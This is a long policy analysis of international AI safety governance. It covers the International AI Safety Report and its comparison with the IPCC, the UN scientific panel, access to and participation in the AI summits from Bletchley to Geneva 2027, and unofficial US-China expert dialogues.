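Governments have timed the report to coincide with the summits. The January 2025 edition came out twelve days before the Paris summit began, and the UK government said it would inform the discussions there. But the summit's closing statement gave safety only weak recognition, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the meeting that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

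The hosts were more welcoming in 2026. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and a British minister each wrote a foreword, and the British minister said the New Delhi summit would showcase the report. The report itself contained no policy recommendations, but Vaishnaw used his foreword to tie safety to inclusion and call for fair access to data and computing power, which were India's priorities for the summit.

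Australia's industry department has published the earlier edition on its website. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) names the country's representative on the panel and the Australian organisations that contributed. Australian officials have at least heard about the report from people they know.

Most of this is circulation, and some could be symbolic use. None of it is instrumental use, in which research changes a decision. The report may well have had a conceptual effect on officials who had to learn the subject quickly. Bengio thinks the debate has matured since late 2023, when he believes it relied mostly on opinion and theory. He is not a disinterested judge, but research has progressed from lacking a comparison with web search to repeatedly testing biological knowledge, which gives his view some support.

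### The comparison with the climate panel

When the UK government launched the review, it said the guiding principles drew on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988. The review and the IPCC differ most in how much power governments have over the text.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, outlines the IPCC's procedure. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from these nominees for their expertise while balancing regions, disciplines and gender. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. They seek agreement through discussion rather than by voting. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms for uncertainty, tied to numerical ranges of likelihood, and may describe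 other interpretations.

Governments then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. Once governments have approved the summary, they are not supposed to reopen its content in climate negotiations. A country would also find it awkward to dispute a finding it had already accepted.

Governments do not approve Bengio's report line by line, so they have less reason to feel bound by it. This arrangement has an advantage when a government leaves. The United States could decline to back the 2026 edition, but it could not block a paragraph or delay publication. Under line-by-line approval, American officials might have stayed and bargained over the text. The report could then have been weaker or later, but it would have had American backing.

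The climate procedure is also slow. The IPCC produced six assessments in its first 37 years, while AI capabilities can change substantially within a year. Seeking consensus can also keep extreme possibilities out of the summary, because scientists agree more easily on expected outcomes they can quantify. Bommasani relays this criticism and points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

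*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national strategic interests. A procedure designed for climate science might therefore suit AI badly even if governments were more patient.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a university research group, suggested a compromise while countries were designing a new UN panel. Working groups would report every six months, and an advisory council could revise the wording by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could hold up a sentence. The UN's final design gives governments even less control over the findings.

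### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provide for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they may add briefs on particular subjects. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the panel does not cover military AI.

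The rules allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as chairs. The rules require one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

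The Assembly had set up the panel by consensus, but the United States requested a vote on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee because of his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank that he helped to manage. Governments evidently still care which country nominates a member, even though members serve as individuals.

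The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report is 59 pages long, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. It covers seven areas, from economics and human rights to child safety, and its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Like Bengio's other report, it describes the evidence dilemma, in which clear proof of a risk may arrive too late to act on.

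NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI* reports that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. This lack of expertise helps to explain why scientific panels exist, since a government without its own institute like AISI can get from a panel an assessment that it could not produce itself.

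The report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings says the UN convened all 193 member states for it. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. The panel's next report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | A bureau of experts, from nominations |
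| Who controls the final text | The chair, with the writers | The panel's members | Authors, with governments approving the summary line by line |
| Main output | Full reports in 2025 and 2026, with updates between them | A yearly report and optional briefs | Six assessments in 37 years |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |

A week after the preliminary report came out, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the panel's independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel had disclosed its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions attached. They also found no published declarations of the members' interests. They said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

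The UN responds that members must disclose any conflicts of interest, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the findings need no UN approval. This addresses the concern that governments might edit the text. But the resolution does not require the disclosures to be public, so it does not fully answer the criticism. In February, the British representative asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method in July.

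They also thought the report played down disagreement. It noted that no member endorsed every point, but did not say which points were disputed or why. Another complaint was that the panel warned about AI companies assessing their own systems, then relied on the companies' evidence for many of its claims about what AI could do. The biological weapons findings in Bengio's other report have the same weakness. Neither body can easily fix it, because both review existing research and companies have the best access to their own models.

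Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to have criticized it out of hostility to the idea, though she may have had her own view of how the panel should work.

### Criticisms of the International AI Safety Report

A yearly report is fast by IPCC standards, but it may still be too slow for AI. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues noted that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The Key Updates were an attempt to keep up with such changes. They help with new capabilities, but studies of how AI affects society take longer, and publishing more often doesn't make their evidence available any sooner.

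The writers also use research that has not been peer reviewed, because waiting for journals would exclude much of the newest work on AI. Bommasani explains that they judge sources by their originality and impact, and by how openly the researchers describe their methods and limitations. Using unreviewed research means that readers depend heavily on the writers' judgement, and so on who the writers are.

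Bengio has the final say over that. Nearly all the institutions the 2026 writers listed are in Europe or North America, though Concordia AI is in Beijing. The advisory panel is much more international, but its members can only comment. A writer from Lagos or Jakarta might give more space to models that fail in local languages, or to countries that use AI but have no say in how companies build it.

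The selection extends beyond people who share Bengio's fears. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, one of the 2026 writers, and Narayanan, a senior adviser, have jointly argued that AI should be treated as a normal technology. Alondra Nelson, a social scientist who has worked on AI and civil rights, was also a senior adviser. Their involvement does not prove that the balance is right, but it makes the report harder to dismiss as the work of one camp.

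Bengio's team justified the narrower scope of the 2026 edition partly by saying that the UN panel would look at the broader concerns. Tucker and colleagues found that the panel's first report, published in July, also emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave less attention to the harms of existing systems. If they are right, harms such as biased programs refusing people loans have been dropped from one report and get little coverage in the other. The panel has promised a fuller report next year, which may fill the gap.

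Bengio now leads both efforts, though he co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa. This should help the two bodies avoid duplicating work. It also gives one scientist unusual influence over what governments read about AI risk, and a mistake in his judgement could affect both reports.

Finally, the report is close to the British government. Britain commissioned it, holds the copyright and provides most of the secretariat through AISI, which does its own research on the same risks. Even an article from a contributor's university, Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, misleadingly called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report".

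The writers reply that they had full discretion over the content, and the rules support them. When it published the first full edition, the UK government (2025) also said that it would host the secretariat only until countries agreed on a long-term international home. A year later they had not found one. British hosting could still affect the report indirectly, for example if ministers cut its funding or staff. But an international body with many member governments might want more control over the text than Britain has claimed.

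### The proposal that NeurIPS should lead

Bommasani wanted scientists to organise agreement among themselves, and the conference he had in mind was NeurIPS, the leading annual meeting of AI researchers. NeurIPS had more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024 and received over 25,000 paper submissions the following year. He calls Bengio's report, which he helped to write, the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy.

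He complains that bringing evidence together does not settle what scientists should conclude from it. Laws on AI often need a threshold to decide which models they cover. An executive order under President Biden applied reporting duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Some researchers think that such thresholds work if governments design them well. Others consider computation a poor guide to risk, or would use it only alongside other measures. Officials who read a synthesis of these positions still have to choose a threshold themselves.

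The EU's AI Act, similarly, requires developers of the most capable models to test them with methods that reflect the "state of the art". Researchers have not agreed on which methods those are. Bommasani thought NeurIPS could help them work it out, and proposed cheap trials. A standing group could meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. The organisers could invite papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, or hold public debates and survey researchers about the same questions.

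He considered several alternatives and thought NeurIPS was better suited than any of them. The International AI Safety Report already takes more than a hundred people many months to produce, so adding this job would be difficult. The summits depend too much on politics. At Bletchley, Vice-President Kamala Harris said that America would address the full range of AI risks, and just over a year later Vance told the Paris meeting that he wanted to talk about opportunity. Other AI conferences attract a narrower range of researchers, and the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI had held only one conference. Advisory groups such as the UN's earlier panel of experts include far fewer people by design.

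Many AI researchers would object to a scientific conference getting involved in policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its subject matter. He would also limit the conference to questions that depend on technical knowledge, such as which tests to trust, and would not have it address whether governments should regulate at all.

He answers the possible objection that researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too, and that people can agree on how to measure something before they agree on the result. Experts dispute how dangerous it is to release powerful models openly, for instance, but Bengio's report found broad agreement that one should ask how much risk a release adds to existing risk. Researchers also agreed on priorities for safety research in the Singapore Consensus of 2025, though priorities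 are easier to agree on than findings.

Industry's role is a harder problem for the proposal. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies help fund NeurIPS, send many of its attendees and have a place in its leadership. He thinks the conference could handle these ties much the way it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, while a legal threshold might affect nearly every large company that supports the conference. NeurIPS would need stricter rules than it uses for papers, and perhaps other sources of funding.

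It would also lack the IPCC's link to governments. By Bommasani's own account, much of the climate panel's influence comes from governments taking part and endorsing the summary. Ministers could ignore a conference statement more easily than one their officials had spent a week negotiating.

Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed. In a later note he doubted that the panel would survive American opposition, though it has so far. But it too synthesises existing research, and if Tucker and colleagues are right that its first report hid disagreements, it has not yet done the work Bommasani wanted NeurIPS to do.

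## Who gets a seat at the summits and what side events add

A summit brings researchers and ministers together for a few days, and the host government decides who attends, who speaks and who sees the draft declaration. Hosts have made summits much more open since 2023, but it is less clear that researchers have gained more say in what governments agree.

### The Bletchley guest list

The day before the first summit, the UK government's list of confirmed attendees had 120 names, not counting the host. Academia and civil society made up the largest group, with 46 names (38%), followed by 40 companies and industry bodies, 27 governments and seven multilateral organisations such as the OECD.

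But a share of names is a poor measure of influence. Some institutions appear more than once. Oxford has separate entries for the university, its Blavatnik School of Government and the Oxford Internet Institute. The categories are also loose. The academic group includes a British government research agency, the funder Open Philanthropy and a company's research arm, Cohere for AI, while Apollo Research and EleutherAI, which both study AI models, are listed as companies. Still, moving all five would change the academic total by only one.

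The government said about 150 representatives came. If so, at least 90 of the 120 bodies sent only one person, who could take part in only one discussion at a time.

The guests also had very different powers. Only governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and diplomats must have settled nearly all of it before the academics arrived on the opening day. On the second day, a smaller group of countries met at leaders' level and agreed a separate statement on safety testing, as Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo led by Oxford researchers.

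The list is better evidence of whom the British government wanted to hear. The government invited sharp critics of the AI industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as groups worried about human extinction, such as the Future of Life Institute. It also invited the Mozilla Foundation, although Mozilla had signed the open letter attacking the summit's focus. No trade union was on the list, including the TUC, which had organised the letter. Only about six of the 46 academic and civil society bodies came from outside Europe and North America, among them the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National University of Singapore.

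According to Velasco and colleagues, the hosts of the Seoul summit invited the same governments and kept the same format as at the previous summit. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* mentioned only "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society.

### How Paris took advice

Britain consulted outsiders mainly in the last few weeks before the Bletchley summit, after fixing its scope. France started months before its own summit. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers involved more than 700 "stakeholders" in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations.

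The summit also had a steering committee, which the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* presents as a source of expertise. The European Commission and EU member states took part in it, according to the summit's press kit, so it was partly a diplomatic body. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, had spent most of her career in the technology sector. She also chaired the board of the École Normale Supérieure, one of France's most prestigious universities, according to her Paris Peace Forum biography.

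Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of France's foreign ministry led the working group on governance. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations as members of the group. Civil society had about a fifth of the places, and universities had no category of their own.

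The group met for seven months. It looked for points of consensus and tried to map what AI governance covers, from technical standards to public policies, and where the needs were. The two co-chairs released the results in a statement that did not bind any government.

Sentences in the summit's final statement are hard to trace back to any of the working groups. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada opens by listing the "academic and research communities" among those who gathered in Paris, but this records only that they attended. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, judged that the working groups had "variable impact" and that outsiders had restricted access to the main meeting.

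Researchers had the most control over the scientific conference that opened the week. Eric Moulines of the École Polytechnique and Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the French institute Inria, directed the preparations, according to the École Polytechnique (2025). The conference ran on 6 and 7 February, with 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants. Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* also records that three French ministers attended.

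The summit began three days later. Negotiators had little time to change a text meant for dozens of governments, so the conference is unlikely to have altered it much, but may have influenced how the ministers who attended thought about AI.

### How New Delhi took advice

India used more channels than France had. According to Hickok and colleagues, the government set up working groups and expert engagement groups, and gave official status to pre-summit events run by other organisations. The working groups' results are on the website of IndiaAI, the government's AI programme.

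Hickok and colleagues do not report how the government picked the members of these groups. They complain that routes to influence across the summits are "often opaque and inconsistent", which leads to a last-minute rush to engage. Responsibility for the pre-summit events is clearer, since the organisers ran them and the government decided which ones to recognise.

One such event took place in Geneva on 8 December 2025. The Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups and academics, organised it with a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* (Komaitis and Hickock, 2025) describes a discussion among government representatives, UN officials, human rights experts and civil society groups from the Global South.

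The participants complained that health, agriculture and education ministries were often missing from international talks on AI, though their fields would feel its effects most directly. They also said that governments without computing power or technical staff could attend meetings but take little part in them. Komaitis and Hickock also wanted summits to build on existing human rights frameworks, such as the UN's principles for business.

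The New Delhi declaration roughly shows how far governments adopted such ideas. More than 90 countries signed it, including the United States and China, and it endorsed "multistakeholder" cooperation, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. But Hickok and colleagues judged that it failed to address human rights and set up no way to track whether countries kept their voluntary commitments. If they are right, governments accepted the general principle but left out the parts that would have required more work from them.

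### What side events do

Side events take place around a summit but outside the governments' negotiations. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts around 100 of them in Paris over about ten days. The French government organised some and had no part in others. About 100 more meetings had taken place around the world in the preceding months under the label "Road to the Summit", according to the summit's press kit.

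The simplest use of a side event is to present research to people who could not get into the main meeting. The AI Fringe, a week of talks and panels centred on the British Library in London, did this for the 2023 Bletchley summit. Academics could publicly respond there to a summit that few of them could attend. Such talks inform journalists and other researchers, but they reach officials only if officials attend or someone briefs them afterwards.

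Side events also help people find allies. In New Delhi, the Global Network Initiative and the Delhi law centre brought together over 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. Alanoca and Okolo mention this event along with AI Safety Connect, the Global South AI Research Colloquium and a symposium on participatory AI research. They think these meetings have become more formal gathering places for the AI ethics and safety communities as the official agenda has narrowed.

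The symposium, known as PAIRS, will hold its third edition alongside the Geneva summit, according to the Social Science Research Council, an American research body. An annual meeting can keep researchers working together as the host government changes, but it can also become a comfortable substitute for the main summit. AI safety researchers who spend a week in New Delhi talking mostly to one another may find new collaborators but make no new contacts in government.

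Some organisers use side events to draft recommendations. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, held 22 events in nine countries between August 2025 and January 2026. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) condenses them into seven recommendations, including local data protection rules in developing countries and coalitions among "tech middle powers" such as India, Japan and Brazil. It also recommends that other countries copy India's digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for things like identity and payments.

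Yadav and colleagues predicted before the summit that the events would "contribute towards the Leaders’ Declaration". The declaration stressed wider access to AI resources and innovation that suits local needs, which ORF's participants had also wanted. But the Indian government had already made "democratising AI resources" one of the summit's seven themes, and ORF designed its events to fit those themes. India's foreign ministry partnered on two of the events, and Indian diplomatic missions partnered on two more. ORF may have influenced the government or spread the government's own ideas to a wider audience.

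More specific proposals would be better evidence. A roundtable in Cairo suggested a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund, and one in Johannesburg proposed an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks in global finance. If governments set up a body with that forum's name and design, it would be much stronger evidence of ORF's influence than a resemblance between themes.

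All these events depend on there being a summit. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summit series because it had produced so little. They preferred to focus on UN and other existing processes.

### Speaking without setting the agenda

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which civil society groups are increasingly invited to speak on panels, but governments still largely exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. They believe the same is true of academics, and they compare the summits to trade shows for the AI industry.

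Their clearest example is from New Delhi. Narendra Modi spoke on the fourth day of the summit to an audience that included heads of state and company executives, but the organisers did not allow civil society to attend. Security may explain part of this, but not why the organisers would admit the head of an AI company and exclude the head of a research institute.

Alanoca and Okolo give a similar account, based on remarks by Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. Nelson also pointed out that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She made these points in the last session of the last day, in a distant room, on what was reportedly the summit's only all-women panel.

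Being excluded for a day mattered less to researchers' influence on the declaration than whether they saw drafts in the preceding weeks and could object to them. Leaders seldom rewrite such a text in front of an audience, so a researcher who sat through Modi's speech would not have helped draft the declaration. Hickok and colleagues report a general lack of set procedures for collecting outside contributions and passing them to the negotiators.

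They have a stake in this, because their own organisations ran the 400-person convening and would gain from a larger role. But their word is not the only evidence for the episode they describe, and they credit India with creating more openings for researchers from developing countries than earlier hosts had.

In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nimalan Nadesalingam, an associate professor who works on AI adoption, argues that companies have pushed academics aside. He claims that around 150 academics attended the New Delhi summit, compared with many hundreds of people from industry. He complains that Modi held a roundtable with chief executives but offered universities nothing comparable.

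He gives no source for the figure of 150, which is hard to reconcile with the organisers' count of 600,000 participants. India has so many university staff that it would be surprising if so few came to an open event in the capital. The figure might make sense if it counted only invited academics or official speakers. His point about the roundtables does not depend on it.

The hosts can fairly reply that they let in people whom earlier summits had kept out. The AI Action Summit press kit describes the Paris meeting as "unprecedented in its inclusiveness" and reports that people around the world wanted to help design and govern AI systems instead of passively consuming them. India went further by opening the New Delhi summit to people such as a doctoral student from Hyderabad, who would have had no chance of getting into Bletchley Park.

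Wider access seems to have had some influence on what governments discuss. Hickok and colleagues themselves credit it with helping to bring equity, sovereignty and inclusion into the discussions. So the disagreement is about how much this influence is worth when governments write the commitments on their own. Researchers who want officials to think differently about AI in African languages may have achieved that in New Delhi, but those who want a binding rule on testing have probably gained little.

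### The Oxford memo's plan

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues, a group of 30 researchers and policy specialists, set out options for how the series might be run. They thought the improvised arrangements had worked well for the first two summits but relied too heavily on each host's abilities and enthusiasm. They took most of their options from the G7, the G20, UN climate conferences and similar bodies.

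| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; regions taking turns; joint hosts | Regions take turns, and countries within a region bid |
| Who runs the preparations? | The host with a small working group; a small lasting team alongside the host; an independent secretariat | A small lasting team alongside the host |
| Who takes part? | The host's choice; members who meet set criteria; a core group plus guests; every country | Two tracks, one for a core group and one wider |
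| Who sets the agenda? | The host; parallel working groups; three successive hosts together; an international steering committee | Three successive hosts, following a plan that a committee of core members keeps up to date |

Bidding to host a summit produces hosts who want the job, but favours rich countries. An independent secretariat would be best at keeping records and checking on past promises, but it would cost more and governments might distrust it. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD and might object to a secretariat there. A host that sets its own agenda has a strong incentive to make the summit succeed, but may drop the previous host's priorities.

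The two tracks are the most important part of the plan. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, which the memo defines in much the same way as Britain defined frontier AI. Its members would have to meet criteria such as strong AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, or AI rules of their own. Velasco and colleagues suggest the EU and 15 countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America, as possible members. Track 2 would include more countries and discuss how AI could serve the public, with the host setting the agenda. Governments would concentrate their political declarations on Track 1.

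Researchers would gain less from this proposal than one might expect, given that researchers wrote it. Leading AI companies would join Track 1, perhaps as observers, but academics and think tanks would have no seats there. The committee in charge of the long-term plan would update it "with expert input", but Velasco and colleagues do not specify who would choose the experts or what would happen if the committee ignored them. Researchers could more easily join Track 2, where governments would make fewer commitments.

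Another recommendation, which might be worth more to them than a seat, is that the core countries meet between the annual summits to discuss technical progress and an interim "State of the Science" report (the original name for Bengio's review). Governments would then have to discuss the scientific findings on a fixed date, before the next summit's declaration was written. None of the channels at Paris or New Delhi guaranteed that.

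The authors knew the summits unusually well, and some had a stake in them. Henry de Zoete had been the British prime minister's adviser on AI, led the work on Bletchley and helped to negotiate the Seoul summit, so the memo's praise for the first two summits is partly a judgement on his own work. Other authors included Bengio and researchers from GovAI, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and several other Chinese institutions. Organisers of earlier summits also gave their views at a workshop in Oxford.

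Two of the memo's authors, Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, worked at Google DeepMind. Wallace, who works on its policy, was one of the main co-authors, and Barnhart had also helped write the July 2023 paper on frontier regulation. Their employer would be an obvious candidate for a place in Track 1, so employees of a likely beneficiary helped write the plan. The recommendation may still be right, because only the developers can carry out a promise to test their models, and the companies' commitments at Seoul were among the most concrete results of the series. According to a note in the memo, the authors did not all agree with every recommendation.

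Hickok and colleagues also want the series to have a secretariat and a predictable way of choosing hosts, but they want nearly the opposite on participation. They propose "mingled tracks", where governments, companies, academics and civil society deliberate together, and cite long-running internet governance forums as models. The main question is whether a larger, more mixed group can still agree on anything demanding.

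The summits so far do not show whether the number of guests affects the results. The small summits at Bletchley and Seoul produced the scientific review and the company commitments. Paris was much larger, and two important governments refused to sign its statement. New Delhi was larger still, yet both the United States and China signed. The change of government in Washington and the blandness of the New Delhi text may explain these results better than the number of guests.

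### Preparations for Geneva

Switzerland became host through a process quite unlike the memo's plan. There was no vote among core members, and the memo does not list Switzerland as a possible core member. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Swiss government declared its interest in January 2026 and that President Guy Parmelin announced the decision in New Delhi on 19 February. That left 16 months to prepare, rather than the two years Velasco and colleagues had recommended. Parmelin named the United Arab Emirates as the host for 2028, though Hickok and colleagues treated that as unconfirmed a month later.

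Switzerland consulted outsiders early. At the government's invitation, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace held a workshop in Zurich on 1 April 2026 for 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society. Two Swiss ambassadors working on AI policy moderated it with the foundation's founder, Daniel Stauffacher. An online call for ideas drew 55 submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event for the Geneva 2027* records that a report on the workshop and the call went to a Swiss government forum on 13 April.

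The government chose the summit's strategic direction on 12 August, four months later, so the Swiss participants had a better chance of changing something than the people Britain consulted in 2023. It is unclear whether they did. The organisers did not name the people behind particular ideas, and they said the report was not a representative survey. Stauffacher also has his own views about the agenda. In September he published a newspaper article about the extreme risks of AI. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* lists the article as part of the organisation's work for the summit.

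Under the August decision, the department responsible for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the work with the foreign and economic ministries, and Gianotti coordinates it as the government's delegate. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. Critics who saw the New Delhi summit as a trade show will want to know who the sponsors are.

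A series of events and consultations called "Road to Geneva" will precede the summit and will be open to researchers as well as governments, companies and civil society. Organisers can announce their events on the summit's website, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. *AI Sovereignty*, from C4DT, a research centre at the Swiss university EPFL, advertises one of the approved events, a conference on 10 November 2026 about how Switzerland can cope with American and Chinese dominance in AI.

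On 1 December, officials and researchers from India and Switzerland met at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru to discuss public AI infrastructure. The office of India's principal scientific adviser organised the meeting with Swissnex, the Swiss government's network for science and innovation abroad. Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build* reported that the participants discussed joint research and shared access to computing resources. The meeting kept the previous host's scientists and officials involved, providing some of the continuity called for in the Oxford memo.

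Swissnex also runs a programme in which participants spend a week in San Francisco meeting AI companies and laboratories, and must then write something like a policy brief or white paper. They will speak at an official side event in Geneva. Others can at least compare what they wrote with the summit's outcome.

Swiss ministers and diplomats have promised researchers and civil society a real part. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process on behalf of about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). He also wanted to connect rule-making more closely with science, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Thomas Schneider, one of the ambassadors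 at the Zurich workshop, had earlier promised in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that Switzerland would bring academic networks together with the many existing forums on AI and help groups with fewer resources find their way around those forums.

The Geneva setting will make some of this harder, because the city is one of the world's most expensive and many researchers from Africa and Asia would need visas. Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to support people who could not otherwise come, and to include civil society in designing the agenda.

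The summit will also run back to back with AI for Good, the annual AI meeting of the UN's telecommunications agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Researchers could attend both on one trip. But Alanoca and Okolo report that technology companies supplied almost half the speakers at AI for Good in 2025, and that the organisers censored the AI ethics researcher Abeba Birhane when she wanted to speak about AI's effects on society.

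## Unofficial dialogues between researchers and officials

Most side events are public, so speakers choose their words carefully. Researchers also meet foreign experts, and sometimes officials, in private. Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 meetings include only outside experts, many of them former officials, and Track 1.5 meetings include serving officials as well.

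Much of this activity involves the United States and China. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) noted that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official meeting on AI. Their experts kept talking, however, and Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, cited 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, as counted by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

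### How the meetings work

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded it, and the two teams met in neutral countries. Professional mediators have also convened dialogues. One of them, the Shaikh Group, which works mainly in the Middle East, arranged two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023 between Chinese experts and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. The meetings stayed secret until the *Financial Times* reported them, in an article that TodayHeadline reposted as *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety*.

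Conveners tend to invite people who know how their own government works. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, later led the American team in the Brookings dialogue (Brookings, 2025). Another dialogue, on the digital economy, met for four days in Beijing in October 2025. Its members were former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

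The meetings are off the record so that people can speak freely. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, attended several in China in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she says that participants are more candid when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Confidentiality also protects governments, which have "total deniability" according to David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). An official can learn how the other side's experts react to an idea without proposing it.

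The digital economy group wrote recommendations for both governments, and former officials can pass on results by calling the people they used to work with. Edelman says officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and hope outside experts will do this work for them.

In Munich in February 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed the first six entries in a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than trying to agree on shared ones. This helps prepare for negotiations, because two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. By June 2026 the dialogue had held 14 rounds and each side had published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial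 Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists, rather than former officials, lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) names informing "intergovernmental processes" as one of its aims. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now organises the series.

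| Meeting | Date | Prominent signatories | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Government measures against worst-case outcomes, and an international process for coordinating on advanced AI |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Hinton, Yao | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Hinton, Yao | Proof from developers that their systems will not cross the red lines, and an international body |
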